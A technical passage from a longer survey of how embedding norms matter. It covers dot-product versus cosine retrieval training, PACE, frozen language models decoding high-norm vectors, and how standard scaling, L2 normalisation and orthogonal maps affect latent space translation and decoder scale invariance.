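| Multi-hop | 50.4 | 57.9 | 57.7 | 57.2 | 58.3 |

Cosine at scale 40 roughly matches DNorm at scale 20 on all three benchmarks. A typical query norm of 2 would double the effective loss scale, so much of DNorm's gain may come from a larger scale, which can be set by hand, rather than from differences between queries. QNorm's lead over cosine also shrinks at scale 40, from 6.8 points to 0.4 on the multi-hop questions and from 3.7 to 0.9 on BEIR. It remains substantial only on BRIGHT, at 3.0 points.

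Document norms contribute to the ranking itself. A Contriever model trained with QNorm scored 33.4 when the ranking used document norms and 27.3 when it used cosine. The 6.1-point difference probably overstates the usable information in the norm, because a model that can store information in the length during training is less likely to store it in the direction as well. The fairer comparison is with a model trained for cosine from the start, as in the tables above.

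The clearest evidence that differences in length between document embeddings matter comes from comparing datasets. For each dataset, Feng and Watanabe measured how much longer the embeddings of relevant documents were than those of irrelevant ones, in standard deviations. Across datasets, this gap correlated with the relative gain from QNorm, at 0.57 for Contriever and 0.68 for RetroMAE. Scaling all embeddings up by the same factor would lengthen both groups alike, so it could not produce such a gap.

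Feng and Watanabe also propose a way to choose between QNorm and DNorm before training. For each method, they compute the condition number of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how unevenly the loss responds to changes in different directions, and pick the method with the lower value. This picked the better method for all three models they tried. But the differences between the values were tiny (3.83 against 3.84 for Contriever, on a logarithmic scale), and random guessing would have a one in eight chance of being right all three times.

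### Models that cannot learn to use it

The same treatment of norms that helped Contriever ruined other retrievers. Feng and Watanabe repeated the experiment with Qwen3-0.6B, a general language model not previously trained for retrieval, and with randomly initialised networks. They also tested E5, a retriever with a built-in step that scales its output to length one, and removed that step for every method except cosine.

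| Model and training data | Benchmark | Cosine | DNorm | QNorm | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 82,000 examples | BEIR | 42.6 | 42.7 | 29.7 | 15.4 |
| Qwen3, 82,000 examples | BRIGHT | 10.4 | 9.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3, 503,000 examples | BEIR | 44.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3, 503,000 examples | BRIGHT | 11.1 | 13.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Contriever's architecture, random start | BEIR | 24.4 | 21.1 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
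| Contriever's architecture, random start | BRIGHT | 3.1 | 3.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| E5, 82,000 examples | BEIR | 45.6 | 24.7 | 30.4 | 26.0 |
| E5, 82,000 examples | BRIGHT | 8.9 | 3.4 | 11.5 | 1.3 |

For Qwen3 and the random networks, the two methods that use document norms in the ranking did worst in every row. Feng and Watanabe suggest that a general language model must learn from scratch how length relates to relevance, and so needs more data. But six times as much data did not help, and on BEIR both methods' scores fell further. DNorm, which ranks by direction, did improve with the extra data.

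E5 with QNorm beat cosine on BRIGHT by 29%, which seems to make it an exception, but nearly all of that gain comes from Pony, one of the benchmark's twelve datasets. QNorm scored 29.3 on Pony and cosine scored 0.4. On the other eleven, QNorm averaged 9.9 and cosine 9.7. E5 did recover under DNorm with 503,000 examples, and DNorm then beat cosine on the multi-hop questions by 59.0 to 52.7.

### Tasks that give it nothing to do

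In some tasks the norm has no role, however well the model trains. If sentence $a$ is similar to sentence $b$, then $b$ is equally similar to $a$, but QNorm gives $\|b\|\cos\theta$ for one order and $\|a\|\cos\theta$ for the other. Feng and Watanabe used rank correlation to measure how well scores matched human ratings of sentence similarity. Contriever reached 0.788 with cosine and 0.784 with the dot product, but only 0.413 and 0.371 when only one sentence kept its norm. The corresponding figures for RetroMAE were 0.749, 0.750, 0.314 and 0.328. The dot product is symmetric, so it avoids this problem, and both models scored about the same with it as with cosine.

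Feng and Watanabe call a task functionally symmetric if its training and scoring together treat the two inputs as interchangeable. They predict that cosine will suit such tasks. They count filling gaps in a knowledge graph as symmetric because the standard score averages performance on guessing the first item of each fact and guessing the last. Cosine performed best in 14 of 16 configurations of this task, and Euclidean distance performed best in the other two.

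CLIP is symmetric for a different reason. Its loss trains it to find both captions for images and images for captions. To test whether the loss is responsible, Feng and Watanabe trained CLIP models in one direction only. A model trained just to find images for captions, with the captions normalised, put the right image first in 23.4% of searches using image norms and 17.6% without them, so the norm had become useful. But this model still did worse than an ordinary two-way model using cosine, which managed 28.0%, and it could hardly find captions for images at all.

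Outside retrieval, the asymmetric tasks mostly favoured methods other than cosine, but seldom because of norms in the ranking:

- *Classifying images from a few examples.* Each new image is a query, and the average of a class's examples acts as the document. DNorm reached 73.1% accuracy, against 72.5% for the usual Euclidean distance and 69.0% for cosine.
- *Recommending films.* On MovieLens-1M, in the configuration for which Feng and Watanabe give scores, cosine reached 4.61, DNorm 5.33 and the dot product 5.35. The films' norms therefore added almost nothing to the ranking. On the smaller MovieLens-100K, QNorm was best in three of four configurations, so there the films' norms did help.

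The norm probably won't help on a symmetric task. It may help on an asymmetric one, but asymmetry is a less reliable predictor. Retrieval is as asymmetric for Qwen3 as for Contriever, so asymmetry alone can't explain why the norm would help one model and not the other.

### Learning the directions first

Li and colleagues studied why training with the dot product can go wrong in models that embed both text and images. After training directly on the dot product, they examined matched pairs of queries and candidates. The correlation between a pair's cosine and the logarithm of the product of its two norms was −0.78, so pairs at wider angles tended to have longer vectors.

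The dot product allows this because length can make up for a poor direction. A pair with a cosine of 0.8 and norms that multiply to 10 scores 8, and so does a pair with a cosine of 0.4 and norms that multiply to 20. The gradients for length and angle interact too, because the softmax probabilities depend on both and determine how far each step changes the length and how far it turns the vector. Li and colleagues also found that the directions crowded into a narrow cone, which gave unrelated queries and candidates high cosines.

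Their method, PACE, has two stages:

1. Train with cosine similarity, changing the weights only through small added matrices (a technique called LoRA). This settles the directions while length has no effect on the loss.
2. Switch to the dot product, and train all the weights of the language model at a tenth of the learning rate.

Both stages give more weight to queries on which the model still performs poorly. After PACE, the correlation between cosine and norm was −0.11. On MMEB, a benchmark of 36 datasets, a model with 0.8 billion parameters ranked the right candidate first 59.0% of the time, 2.0 points better than the best comparable method. A model with 2 billion parameters did so 67.3% of the time, 2.4 points better than the best comparable method.

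The dot product accounts for only part of this. When Li and colleagues kept cosine in the second stage and left the rest unchanged, the smaller model scored 57.2, so switching to the dot product added 1.8 points overall, with 3.1 on retrieval and just 0.2 on classification. Training all the weights in the second stage mattered more, since keeping LoRA there lowered the score to 54.1. Starting with the dot product and ending with cosine scored 2.9 points lower than PACE's order.

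Li and colleagues take the near-zero correlation as a sign that norm and direction now carry complementary information. But a low correlation rules out only a linear relationship, and two unrelated quantities need not both be useful. The 1.8-point gain is better evidence, but the comparison changed both training and ranking, so some of the gain may come from better directions, as it did with DNorm.

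Their theory only partly explains the second stage. Switching to it after 2,000 or 4,000 of the first stage's 7,847 steps gave 58.3 and 58.5, while switching at the end gave 56.9. Their proof might lead one to expect the best results from switching at the end, because it shows that length and angle interact less at the switch if the model already gives the right candidate a probability close to one. Li and colleagues suggest that a fully trained first stage leaves the model less able to adapt.

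### A frozen language model that needs long vectors

In retrieval, changing the norms changed the results by at most a few points, except where training failed. Zeng and Tan (2026), in *Frozen LLMs are Native Decoders for High-Norm Semantic Vectors*, describe a decoder that stops working when the norms are too small. Their encoder compresses text into vectors, which the decoder, a language model, takes as input in place of words. The language model's weights stay fixed, so the encoder has to learn to produce vectors that the model can use.

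They began with single sentences. The language model processes a caption, a small trained network turns its final internal state into one vector, and the same language model then has to reconstruct the caption from that vector. Given the first half of each caption, Mistral-7B completed the second half with a word-overlap score of 13.2. With the vector as well it reached 65.4, close to the 67.3 it reached with the full text in front of it. The vectors that the encoders learned to produce were extraordinarily long:

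| Language model | Mean norm of an ordinary token | Mean norm of a compressed sentence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.54 | 299 | 194 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.93 | 199 | 214 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.38 | 279 | 202 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.17 | 236 | 1,386 |

To test whether the length was necessary, Zeng and Tan used a version that compresses whole documents into one vector for every four tokens. They multiplied all the vectors by the same factor, from 1.0 down to 0.1, which shortened them without changing their directions. As the factor fell, Mistral's answers to questions about the documents got steadily worse on all four datasets, and at 0.1 the scores were close to zero. Since only the length changed, this is causal evidence that the decoder needs it. Zeng and Tan cautiously call high norm an "enabling factor". They found that most of the model's attention goes to the long vectors, but could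 not tell whether this is because long vectors attract attention or because the model fails to detect short ones.

The experiment shows that the language model needs a large overall scale. It does not test whether differences in norm between inputs matter, because multiplying every vector by the same factor leaves the ratios between their norms unchanged. One could test this by giving every compressed vector the same large norm and seeing whether the answers got worse. Zeng and Tan found that vectors standing for sixteen tokens ended up with about twice the norm of those standing for four, but the two sets came from separately trained encoders, so this is also a difference in overall scale. If the language model needs only the overall scale, discarding the norms in translation would do no lasting harm, because a single multiplier can restore that scale.

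## Standard scaling and L2 normalisation: what each removes

Before fitting a map between two spaces, one can rescale the embeddings in two ways. Standard scaling works on one coordinate at a time, and L2 normalisation works on one embedding at a time:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i} \quad \text{(standard scaling)}, \qquad \hat{x} = \frac{x}{\|x\|} \quad \text{(L2 normalisation)}.$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of coordinate $i$ over the anchors. Maiorca and colleagues compute them separately for the source and target spaces.

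### From one space to the other

With standard scaling, the whole translation fits into one formula. Let $D_X$ and $D_Y$ be diagonal matrices holding the standard deviations of the source and target coordinates, $\mu_X$ and $\mu_Y$ the two means, and $R$ the fitted map. A new embedding $x$ becomes

$$y = D_Y\, R\, D_X^{-1} (x - \mu_X) + \mu_Y.$$

Reading from right to left, we subtract the source mean, divide by the source's standard deviations, apply the map, multiply by the target's standard deviations and add the target's mean. The result has the offset and spread of the embeddings the target decoder was trained on.

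Even if $R$ is orthogonal, the product $D_Y R D_X^{-1}$ usually isn't. Suppose $R$ is the identity, the two source coordinates both have a standard deviation of 1, and the target coordinates have standard deviations of 4 and 1. The translation then stretches the first axis fourfold. So a translation with an orthogonal $R$ can still change the lengths of the original embeddings and the angles between them.

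With L2 normalisation, the formula is $y = R\hat{x}$. If $R$ is orthogonal, every output has length one, and multiplying by a typical target norm restores the overall scale.

If the two spaces have different dimensions, padding the smaller one with zeros changes no lengths or angles. But a padded coordinate is constant, so its standard deviation is zero and standard scaling must skip it. If the target space is the smaller one, the map can also put part of a vector into the padded coordinates, for which the decoder has no inputs. For example, if an orthogonal map produces (0.6, 0.8) and the second coordinate is padding, the decoder receives a vector of length 0.6 instead of 1. An orthogonal map is therefore guaranteed to preserve the lengths of the vectors the decoder receives only if the target space has at least as many dimensions as the source.

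### What one can undo

Anyone who keeps the means and standard deviations can reverse standard scaling, since $x_i = \sigma_i z_i + \mu_i$, except in coordinates that are constant over the anchors, where scaling would divide by zero. L2 normalisation sends both (1, 1) and (2, 2) to (0.71, 0.71), and they can't be distinguished afterwards using any statistics about the anchors. One could store each input's norm and multiply it back in after translation, but the target decoder may require a different pattern of norms.

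The operations also ignore different changes to the embeddings:

| Change to the embeddings | Result of standard scaling | Result of L2 normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all of them by one positive number | Same | Same |
| Multiply each by its own positive number | Different | Same |
| Add the same vector to all of them | Same | Different |
| Stretch one coordinate | Same | Different |
| Rotate all of them | Different, and not just rotated | Rotated in the same way |

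The last row matters for translation, because the spaces of two networks often differ by roughly a rotation. Take the points (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), where two vectors are three times as long as the others. Standard scaling gives all four a length of 1.41, so the difference in norm disappears. Now rotate the points by 45°. Both coordinates have a standard deviation of 1.58, so standard scaling shrinks everything equally, and the long vectors are still three times as long as the short ones. A rotation matches the original sets exactly, but no orthogonal map can match the rescaled ones. (A general linear map still can.)

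### A worked example

Embeddings often lie far from the origin, like the four in this table. These four have a mean of (13, 2) and standard deviations of 2.24 and 0.71 along the two dimensions.

| Embedding | Norm | After standard scaling | Norm after standard scaling | After L2 normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) | 10.05 | (−1.34, −1.41) | 1.95 | (0.995, 0.100) |
| (12, 2) | 12.17 | (−0.45, 0) | 0.45 | (0.986, 0.164) |
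| (14, 3) | 14.32 | (0.45, 1.41) | 1.48 | (0.978, 0.210) |
| (16, 2) | 16.12 | (1.34, 0) | 1.34 | (0.992, 0.124) |

Standard scaling spreads the points out around the origin, but it changes their order by length. The vector with the largest raw norm, (16, 2), becomes the third longest, and the one with the smallest, (10, 1), becomes the longest. The raw norm is the distance from the origin, which here depends mostly on how far a point lies along the direction of the mean. After standard scaling, length is the distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. One can still recover the raw norm from the full rescaled vector, the mean and the standard deviations.

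After standard scaling, the average squared length of the anchors equals the number of dimensions, here 2, as long as no coordinate is constant across the anchors. The rescaled anchors have the same overall scale in both spaces, so the map doesn't have to account for a difference in scale.

L2 normalisation leaves the four points bunched together, with every pairwise cosine above 0.99, because the large shared mean dominates each vector's direction. A map fitted to these vectors can achieve a small error by matching little more than the mean.

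### Centring before L2 normalisation

One can also subtract the mean, then divide each vector by its length. The four embeddings become (−0.95, −0.32), (−1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (1, 0), and their cosines now range from −1 to 0.95. This removes the offset, as standard scaling does, but also discards each embedding's distance from the mean. The second embedding is 1 unit from the mean and the fourth is 3 units away, yet both end up with length one. Embeddings very close to the mean can end up with almost arbitrary directions, since a small error can reverse them.

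The offset may matter less than the example suggests. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (Gupta, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) translates between CLIP and similar models, whose embeddings already have length one. It subtracts the source mean, applies an orthogonal map and adds the target mean. Centring raised the cosine between translated embeddings and their targets, but had almost no effect on whether an embedding's nearest neighbour belonged to the right class.

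Centring helps more when the embeddings fall into groups with separate means. CLIP, for example, places images and captions in different regions, which makes it hard to rank a picture against a text document. *When Embedding Models Meet* (Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) compared several remedies on searches over mixed collections. Aligning the two groups with an orthogonal map and then centring them worked best overall, and consistently beat centring alone.

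For word vectors, one also has to choose which mean to subtract. The plain mean counts every word in the vocabulary equally, although "the" is more than a million times as common in English text as "isotropy". The alternative is to weight each word by its frequency. Suppose one common word sits at 0 on some axis and nine rare words sit at 10. If the common word makes up 91% of the text and each rare word 1%, the plain mean is 9 and the frequency-weighted mean is 0.9. Yokoi and colleagues recommend the weighted mean. Their method, Zipfian whitening, also uses word frequencies when it evens out the spread of the vectors.

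They tested it by averaging word vectors into sentence vectors and comparing cosines with human ratings of sentence similarity:

| Treatment | GloVe, words weighted equally | GloVe, weighted by frequency | Word2vec, words weighted equally | Word2vec, weighted by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centring | 45.2 | 52.3 | 55.9 | 58.8 |
| Whitening | 52.2 | 66.9 | 56.0 | 66.5 |

Untreated vectors scored 46.2 for GloVe and 57.0 for word2vec, so centring with equal weights made both slightly worse. The same choice of weights arises in translation if the anchors are words drawn evenly from a vocabulary. Anchors drawn from running text, such as sentences or individual occurrences of words, already reflect word frequency, so they need no weights.

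### A few very large coordinates

In many language models, a few coordinates are much larger than the rest. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, call them rogue dimensions. In XLNet's final layer, one of the 768 coordinates has a mean of 180, while the others average about −0.08. In each of the two layers before it, a single coordinate accounts for about 99% of the average cosine similarity between random tokens. Word2vec and GloVe have no coordinate that dominates in this way.

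Timkey and van Schijndel removed the largest coordinate from XLNet's final layer and recomputed the cosines. The new values explained only 3% of the variance in the old ones, compared with 99.8% for word2vec. Yet setting the dominant coordinates to zero in the final layer barely changed the predictions of XLNet or GPT-2. This mismatch between the coordinates' effect on cosines and their effect on predictions was smaller in BERT. The values of the dominant coordinates often depended on whether the token was a full stop or came first in the text.

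If one coordinate is far larger than the rest, the norm nearly equals that coordinate's absolute value, so the norm may mainly reflect punctuation or position.

L2 normalisation doesn't reduce the imbalance, and it also makes the other coordinates vary with the large one. The vectors (50, 1, 2) and (100, 1, 2) differ only in their first coordinate, but L2 normalisation turns them into about (1, 0.02, 0.04) and (1, 0.01, 0.02). The second and third coordinates, which were the same in both vectors, now differ between them by a factor of two.

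Standard scaling gives the large coordinate the same spread as every other. Timkey and van Schijndel found that, of four treatments, it brought cosines closest to human ratings of word similarity, with improvements everywhere except the early layers of BERT. Subtracting the mean alone did not help in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because the large coordinates there also vary a great deal. But standard scaling also magnifies coordinates that hardly vary, including any noise in them.

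### Which differences a map can absorb

After rescaling, the map must account for any remaining differences between the two spaces. Maiorca and colleagues use four kinds of map, and the table also includes an orthogonal map with a single scale factor.

| Map | How to fit it | Absorbs an offset | Absorbs overall scale | Absorbs stretching along some directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affine, $Rx + b$ | Gradient descent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
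| Linear, $Rx$ | Least squares | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Orthogonal with scale, $sQx$ | Procrustes, then fit $s$ | No | Yes | No |
| Orthogonal, $Qx$ | Procrustes | No | No | No |
| Linear made orthogonal | Least squares, then set all stretching factors to one | No | No | No |

For any linear map $R$, $\|Rx\| = \|x\|\,\|R\hat{x}\|$, where $\hat{x}$ is the unit vector in the direction of $x$. The map scales length by a factor that depends only on direction, and for an orthogonal map this factor is always one. A linear map can therefore correct a difference in norms between two spaces only to the extent that the difference depends on direction. If the source embeddings of two inputs are (1, 1) and (2, 2), the second will still be twice as long as the first after any linear map, even if the target network gives both inputs the same length.

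Procrustes analysis finds the best orthogonal map directly. Put the source anchors in the columns of a matrix $X$ and the target anchors in the columns of $Y$. The total squared error is

$$\|QX - Y\|^2 = \|X\|^2 + \|Y\|^2 - 2 \sum_i (Qx_i) \cdot y_i,$$

where the norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Since $Q$ changes no lengths, the first two terms are fixed, and minimising the error means maximising the sum of dot products. The singular value decomposition writes $YX^{\top}$ as $U \Sigma V^{\top}$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $\Sigma$ is diagonal with no negative entries. The sum of dot products then equals the sum of the entries of $\Sigma$, each multiplied by a diagonal entry of $U^{\top} Q V$. That matrix is orthogonal, so none of its entries can exceed one, and the sum is largest when they all equal one on the diagonal. This gives $Q = UV^{\top}$.

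The norms therefore influence the fit even when the map can't change them. A pair of anchors with norms of 10 contributes $100\cos\theta$ to the sum, while a pair with norms of 1 contributes $\cos\theta$, so the map mostly aligns the pairs with large norms. L2 normalisation gives every pair equal weight, so it removes the norms and also changes the map.

To remove a difference in overall scale, *The Geometric Alignment Tax* (2026), a study of scientific foundation models, centres both sets of embeddings, rotates one onto the other, then fits a single multiplier $s$. The best multiplier is the sum of the entries of $\Sigma$ divided by $\|X\|^2$. It equals the ratio of the two scales only if the rotation matches the directions perfectly. If all anchors have length one and the average cosine after rotation is 0.8, then $s = 0.8$, and every translated vector is 20% too short. Least-squares linear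 maps also tend to shrink what they can't predict.

The last map in the table is the least-squares solution with its singular values (the diagonal entries of $\Sigma$) replaced by ones. It equals the Procrustes map if the centred source coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal spread. Standard scaling equalises the spread but doesn't remove correlations, so in practice the two maps differ, and the Procrustes map has the smaller error on the anchors.

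Maystre and colleagues prove that an orthogonal map can closely align two sets of embeddings if their dot products are similar. If the dot products within one set of $d$-dimensional embeddings differ from those within the other by $\delta$ on average (as a root mean square), the best orthogonal map leaves an average squared distance of at most $\sqrt{2d}\,\delta$ between corresponding embeddings. With 768 dimensions and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound is 0.39, which for vectors of length one means an average cosine of at least 0.80. The actual distances between seven text embedding models were well below the bound. Dot products depend on length, so the condition fails if the vectors in one space are twice as long as those in the other, even when all the angles agree.

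A broader class of maps always fits the anchors at least as well as a narrower one, but doesn't always translate better. Maystre and colleagues searched documents embedded by one model using queries translated from another. The orthogonal map generally beat the unconstrained linear one, especially when the queries came from the stronger model. The linear map sometimes won when they came from the weaker one. Gupta and colleagues fitted maps on images and applied them to captions. Linear maps and small neural networks brought the images closer to their targets than orthogonal maps did, but did worse on the captions. Since those embeddings all had length one, the experiment can't show whether a broader map would help when the norms differ.

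### The case for unit length in word translation

L2 normalisation became common in translation through work on bilingual dictionaries. Mikolov and colleagues showed in 2013 that a linear map, fitted to a list of known translations, could carry English word vectors close to their Spanish equivalents. Xing, Liu and colleagues objected in *Normalized Word Embedding and Orthogonal Transform for Bilingual Word Translation* (2015) that this procedure used three different measures of closeness: the dot product for skip-gram training, squared distance for fitting the map, and cosine similarity for finding the nearest Spanish word.

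If all vectors have length one, the three measures agree, because $u \cdot v = \cos\theta$ and

$$\|u - v\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta.$$

The translated vectors must then have length one too, and an orthogonal map guarantees this. Gupta and colleagues prove a converse, that a linear map must be orthogonal if it takes enough different unit vectors to unit vectors. Two aren't enough, even in the plane. The map that sends (1, 0) to itself and (0, 1) to (0.6, 0.8) preserves both lengths, but it stretches (0.71, 0.71) to a length of 1.26. In 768 dimensions, the proof needs at least 295,296 unit vectors.

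Xing and colleagues did not wait until after training to normalise. They divided each word vector by its length every time training updated it. They then fitted the map by gradient steps on the cosine, making the matrix orthogonal after each step. The table shows how often the nearest Spanish word was the right translation, for 6,000 frequent English words under cross-validation:

| Dimensions (English, Spanish) | Ordinary vectors, linear map | Unit vectors, orthogonal map |
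|---|---|---|
| 300, 300 | 30.4% | 39.0% |
| 500, 500 | 25.8% | 39.9% |
| 700, 700 | 20.7% | 41.0% |
| 800, 200 | 35.4% | 40.1% |

The comparison changes the vectors, the map and the fitting objective at once, so it can't show how much unit length contributed. The linear map gets steadily worse from 300 to 700 dimensions, while the orthogonal one doesn't. This looks like overfitting, which the orthogonal constraint would reduce regardless of the vectors' norms.

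Later results for Spanish also suggest that unit length was not the main cause. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Are Girls Neko or Shōjo?*, fitted orthogonal maps to fastText word vectors, with dictionaries of 5,000 English words. For Spanish, normalisation made almost no difference, but for Japanese it made a great deal:

| From English to | No normalisation | Centring, then L2, once | Five alternating rounds |
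|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.4% | 81.3% | 81.5% |
| Chinese | 32.5% | 41.1% | 44.2% |
| Japanese | 1.7% | 12.3% | 44.3% |

Zhang and colleagues point out that an orthogonal map can be exact only if each word's vector has the same length as its translation's and the mean vectors of the two languages also have the same length. Giving every vector length one and each language a mean of zero satisfies both requirements, but centring and L2 normalisation each partly undo the other. In the worked example, the four vectors had a mean of (−0.06, 0.10) after centring and L2 normalisation, and subtracting that mean would leave lengths between 0.94 and 1.06. Zhang and colleagues therefore alternate the two operations and prove that the process converges.

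The treatment also helped a method whose linear map is not orthogonal, raising its score from 50.5% to 83.9% for Spanish and from 14.6% to 56.3% for Japanese. So the fact that orthogonal maps can't change lengths is not the only reason the treatment helps. In all these experiments, though, the task was to find the nearest word, and the search ignored the translated vector's length. The argument for unit length is much weaker when the translated vector goes to a decoder that responds to length.

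### Relative representations

The shared anchor coordinates from *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* need no fitted map. The relative representation of an embedding $x$ lists its cosine similarities to $k$ anchor embeddings:

$$r(x) = \big(\cos(x, a_1),\ \cos(x, a_2),\ \dots,\ \cos(x, a_k)\big).$$

The relative representation of $x = (2, 0)$ with anchors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) is (1, 0.6), its cosine similarity to each anchor. Doubling $x$, rotating the whole space, or multiplying all the embeddings by three leaves this representation unchanged. Cosine similarity includes L2 normalisation, so the method discards the norms of both the inputs and the anchors.

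Shifting the space does change the relative representation. If we add (10, 0) to all three vectors, it becomes (1, 0.997), and the two anchors are almost interchangeable. The method therefore assumes that both spaces are already roughly centred. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues justify this assumption by pointing out that many networks contain normalisation layers that centre their embeddings.

The test of relative representations used about 20,000 English words that have both a fastText and a word2vec vector, with 300 random words as anchors. The average cosine was 0.01 between a word's two original vectors and 0.86 between its two relative representations. With relative representations, a word's closest match in the other space was usually the word itself.

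The squared length of a relative representation, $\|r(x)\|^2$, is the sum of the squared cosines between the embedding and the anchors. It depends only on how closely the embedding's direction aligns with the anchors, so it can't replace the embedding's norm, which taking cosines removes.

Moschella (2024), in *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks*, treats direct translation as the special case in which one of the two spaces stays as it is. Relative representations change both. Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Translation via Inverse Relative Projection*, combine the two approaches by computing the cosines in the source space and then inverting the operation in the target space. Let $A_Y$ be the matrix whose rows are the target anchors, each scaled to length one. The relative representation of a target direction $u$ is $A_Y u$, so one can recover $u$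 by solving

$$A_Y\, u = r(x).$$

With at least as many independent anchors as dimensions, this has at most one exact solution, and least squares gives the closest fit when the angles in the two spaces differ slightly. The result is a vector in the target's coordinates, which an existing decoder can take as input. The solution gives only the vector's direction, so its length has to come from another source unless the decoder doesn't need it.

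## When a decoder can do without the norm

A decoder $D$ is scale-invariant if $D(\alpha x) = D(x)$ for every embedding $x$ and every positive number $\alpha$. Choosing $\alpha = 1/\|x\|$ gives $D(\hat{x}) = D(x)$, so L2 normalisation doesn't change the output of such a decoder. Many classifiers have only a weaker property, which is that rescaling $x$ changes the probabilities but not which class has the highest score. This is enough if only accuracy matters, but not if a system refers a case to a person whenever the top probability is below 90%. The weaker property doesn't apply to an image generator, which has no classes.

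Maiorca and colleagues point out that translation with L2 normalisation needs a scale-invariant decoder. They did not train their classifiers to be scale-invariant, so they assumed invariance and defended the assumption with an argument about the softmax function and two experiments.

### Linear classifiers and the temperature argument

A linear classifier without a bias computes one score per class, $z = Wx$. Multiplying $x$ by $\alpha$ multiplies every score by $\alpha$, which can't change their order. It does change the probabilities. The softmax function often includes a temperature $T$,

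$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

and multiplying the scores by $\alpha$ is the same as setting $T = 1/\alpha$. With scores of 2 and 1, the first class gets a probability of 0.73. If the embedding is five times as long, the probability is 0.993, and if it is a tenth as long, 0.52. The face-recognition method *SphereFace* (2017) removes the biases and also gives each class's weight vector length one. The score of class $i$ is then $\|x\|\cos\theta_i$, so the class depends only on angles, while the norm still affects the confidence.

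A bias can change the class. Suppose that the scores of two classes are $z_1$ and $z_2 + 1$. For $z = (3, 1)$ they are 3 and 2, and class one wins. Scaled to length one, $z$ becomes (0.95, 0.32), the scores become 0.95 and 1.32, and class two wins. In general, class one beats class two when

$$\alpha\,(z_1 - z_2) > b_2 - b_1.$$

In the example this means $2\alpha > 1$, so the class changes once the vector is less than half its original length. The biases stop mattering for very long vectors, unless two classes are tied without them. When vectors are very short, the classifier gives every input the same class because only the biases matter.

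Maiorca and colleagues write the rescaled layer as $y = \alpha Wx + b$ and conclude that the factor $\alpha$ passes through the classifier and acts like a softmax temperature. But $\alpha$ multiplies only the first term. Taking it out of the whole expression gives

$$\alpha W x + b = \alpha\left(Wx + \frac{b}{\alpha}\right),$$

which is a change of temperature together with a change in the biases. The argument is exact if the biases are zero (or equal for all classes), and it works in practice if differences between biases are small compared with differences between scores. Maiorca and colleagues repeat it in the 2024 paper on inverse relative projection with the same $b$ in the formula, although they now call the evidence formal rather than empirical.

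The main classifiers in the 2023 stitching experiments were linear support vector machines. These have no softmax, but they compare linear scores that normally include a bias, so the condition on the biases applies to them too.

### Hidden layers

ReLU, the most common activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero. For positive $\alpha$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha z) = \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, so scaling the input scales the output by the same factor. *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias* (Geng, Ye and colleagues, 2022) shows that the same is true of convolutions, pooling and skip connections, as long as no layer has a bias. Multiplying the input of a network built from these parts by $\alpha$ therefore multiplies its final scores by $\alpha$ and leaves the predicted class unchanged.

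They trained image classifiers with and without biases and then multiplied the test images by a constant, which lowers the contrast. Here the input is a picture instead of an embedding, but the algebra is the same. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Dataset and network | Biases | × 1 | × 0.25 | × 0.1 | × 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | Yes | 88.1 | 87.1 | 79.5 | 16.3 |
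| MNIST, fully connected | No | 88.3 | 88.3 | 88.3 | 88.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | Yes | 89.1 | 67.1 | 24.2 | 10.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | No | 89.0 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | Yes | 67.6 | 19.9 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | No | 67.3 | 67.3 | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | Yes | 75.4 | 66.7 | 47.3 | 0.2 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | No | 73.8 | 73.8 | 73.8 | 73.8 |

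Leaving out the biases lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points. In networks with biases, reducing the contrast to a quarter lowered accuracy by one point on MNIST and 48 on CIFAR-100, so we can't judge how sensitive a network is just from knowing that it has biases. Sensitivity also depends on training. When Geng and colleagues added rescaled images to the training set, the networks with biases roughly matched those without them down to a scaling factor of 0.01, but still did poorly at 0.001.

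For a ReLU network with biases, one can say exactly what rescaling does. With one hidden layer,

$$W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha W_1 x + b_1) + b_2 = \alpha\left[W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(W_1 x + \frac{b_1}{\alpha}\right) + \frac{b_2}{\alpha}\right],$$

and the same step works for any number of layers. Making the input four times shorter has the same effect on the predicted class as making every bias four times larger. Making the input much longer has the same effect as deleting the biases. Predictions therefore settle down as $\alpha$ grows, though not necessarily on the class that the network predicted originally.

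Maiorca and colleagues extend their claim to any activation function with a monotonic interval, a range of inputs over which it only rises or only falls. They suggest rescaling embeddings to about the average norm in the training data, so that the inputs stay in that range. But monotonicity doesn't guarantee that rescaling leaves the predicted class unchanged. In a network with no biases and the two scores $\tanh(x_1)$ and $1.2\tanh(x_2)$, the input $(3, 1)$ gives 0.995 and 0.914, so the network predicts class one. Doubling the input to $(6, 2)$ gives 1.000 and 1.157, so it predicts class two. The function tanh rises everywhere, but it flattens out near 1, so doubling the input raises the second score much more than the first. Rescaling to the average training norm still makes sense, because a decoder is more likely to behave normally at the norms it was trained on.

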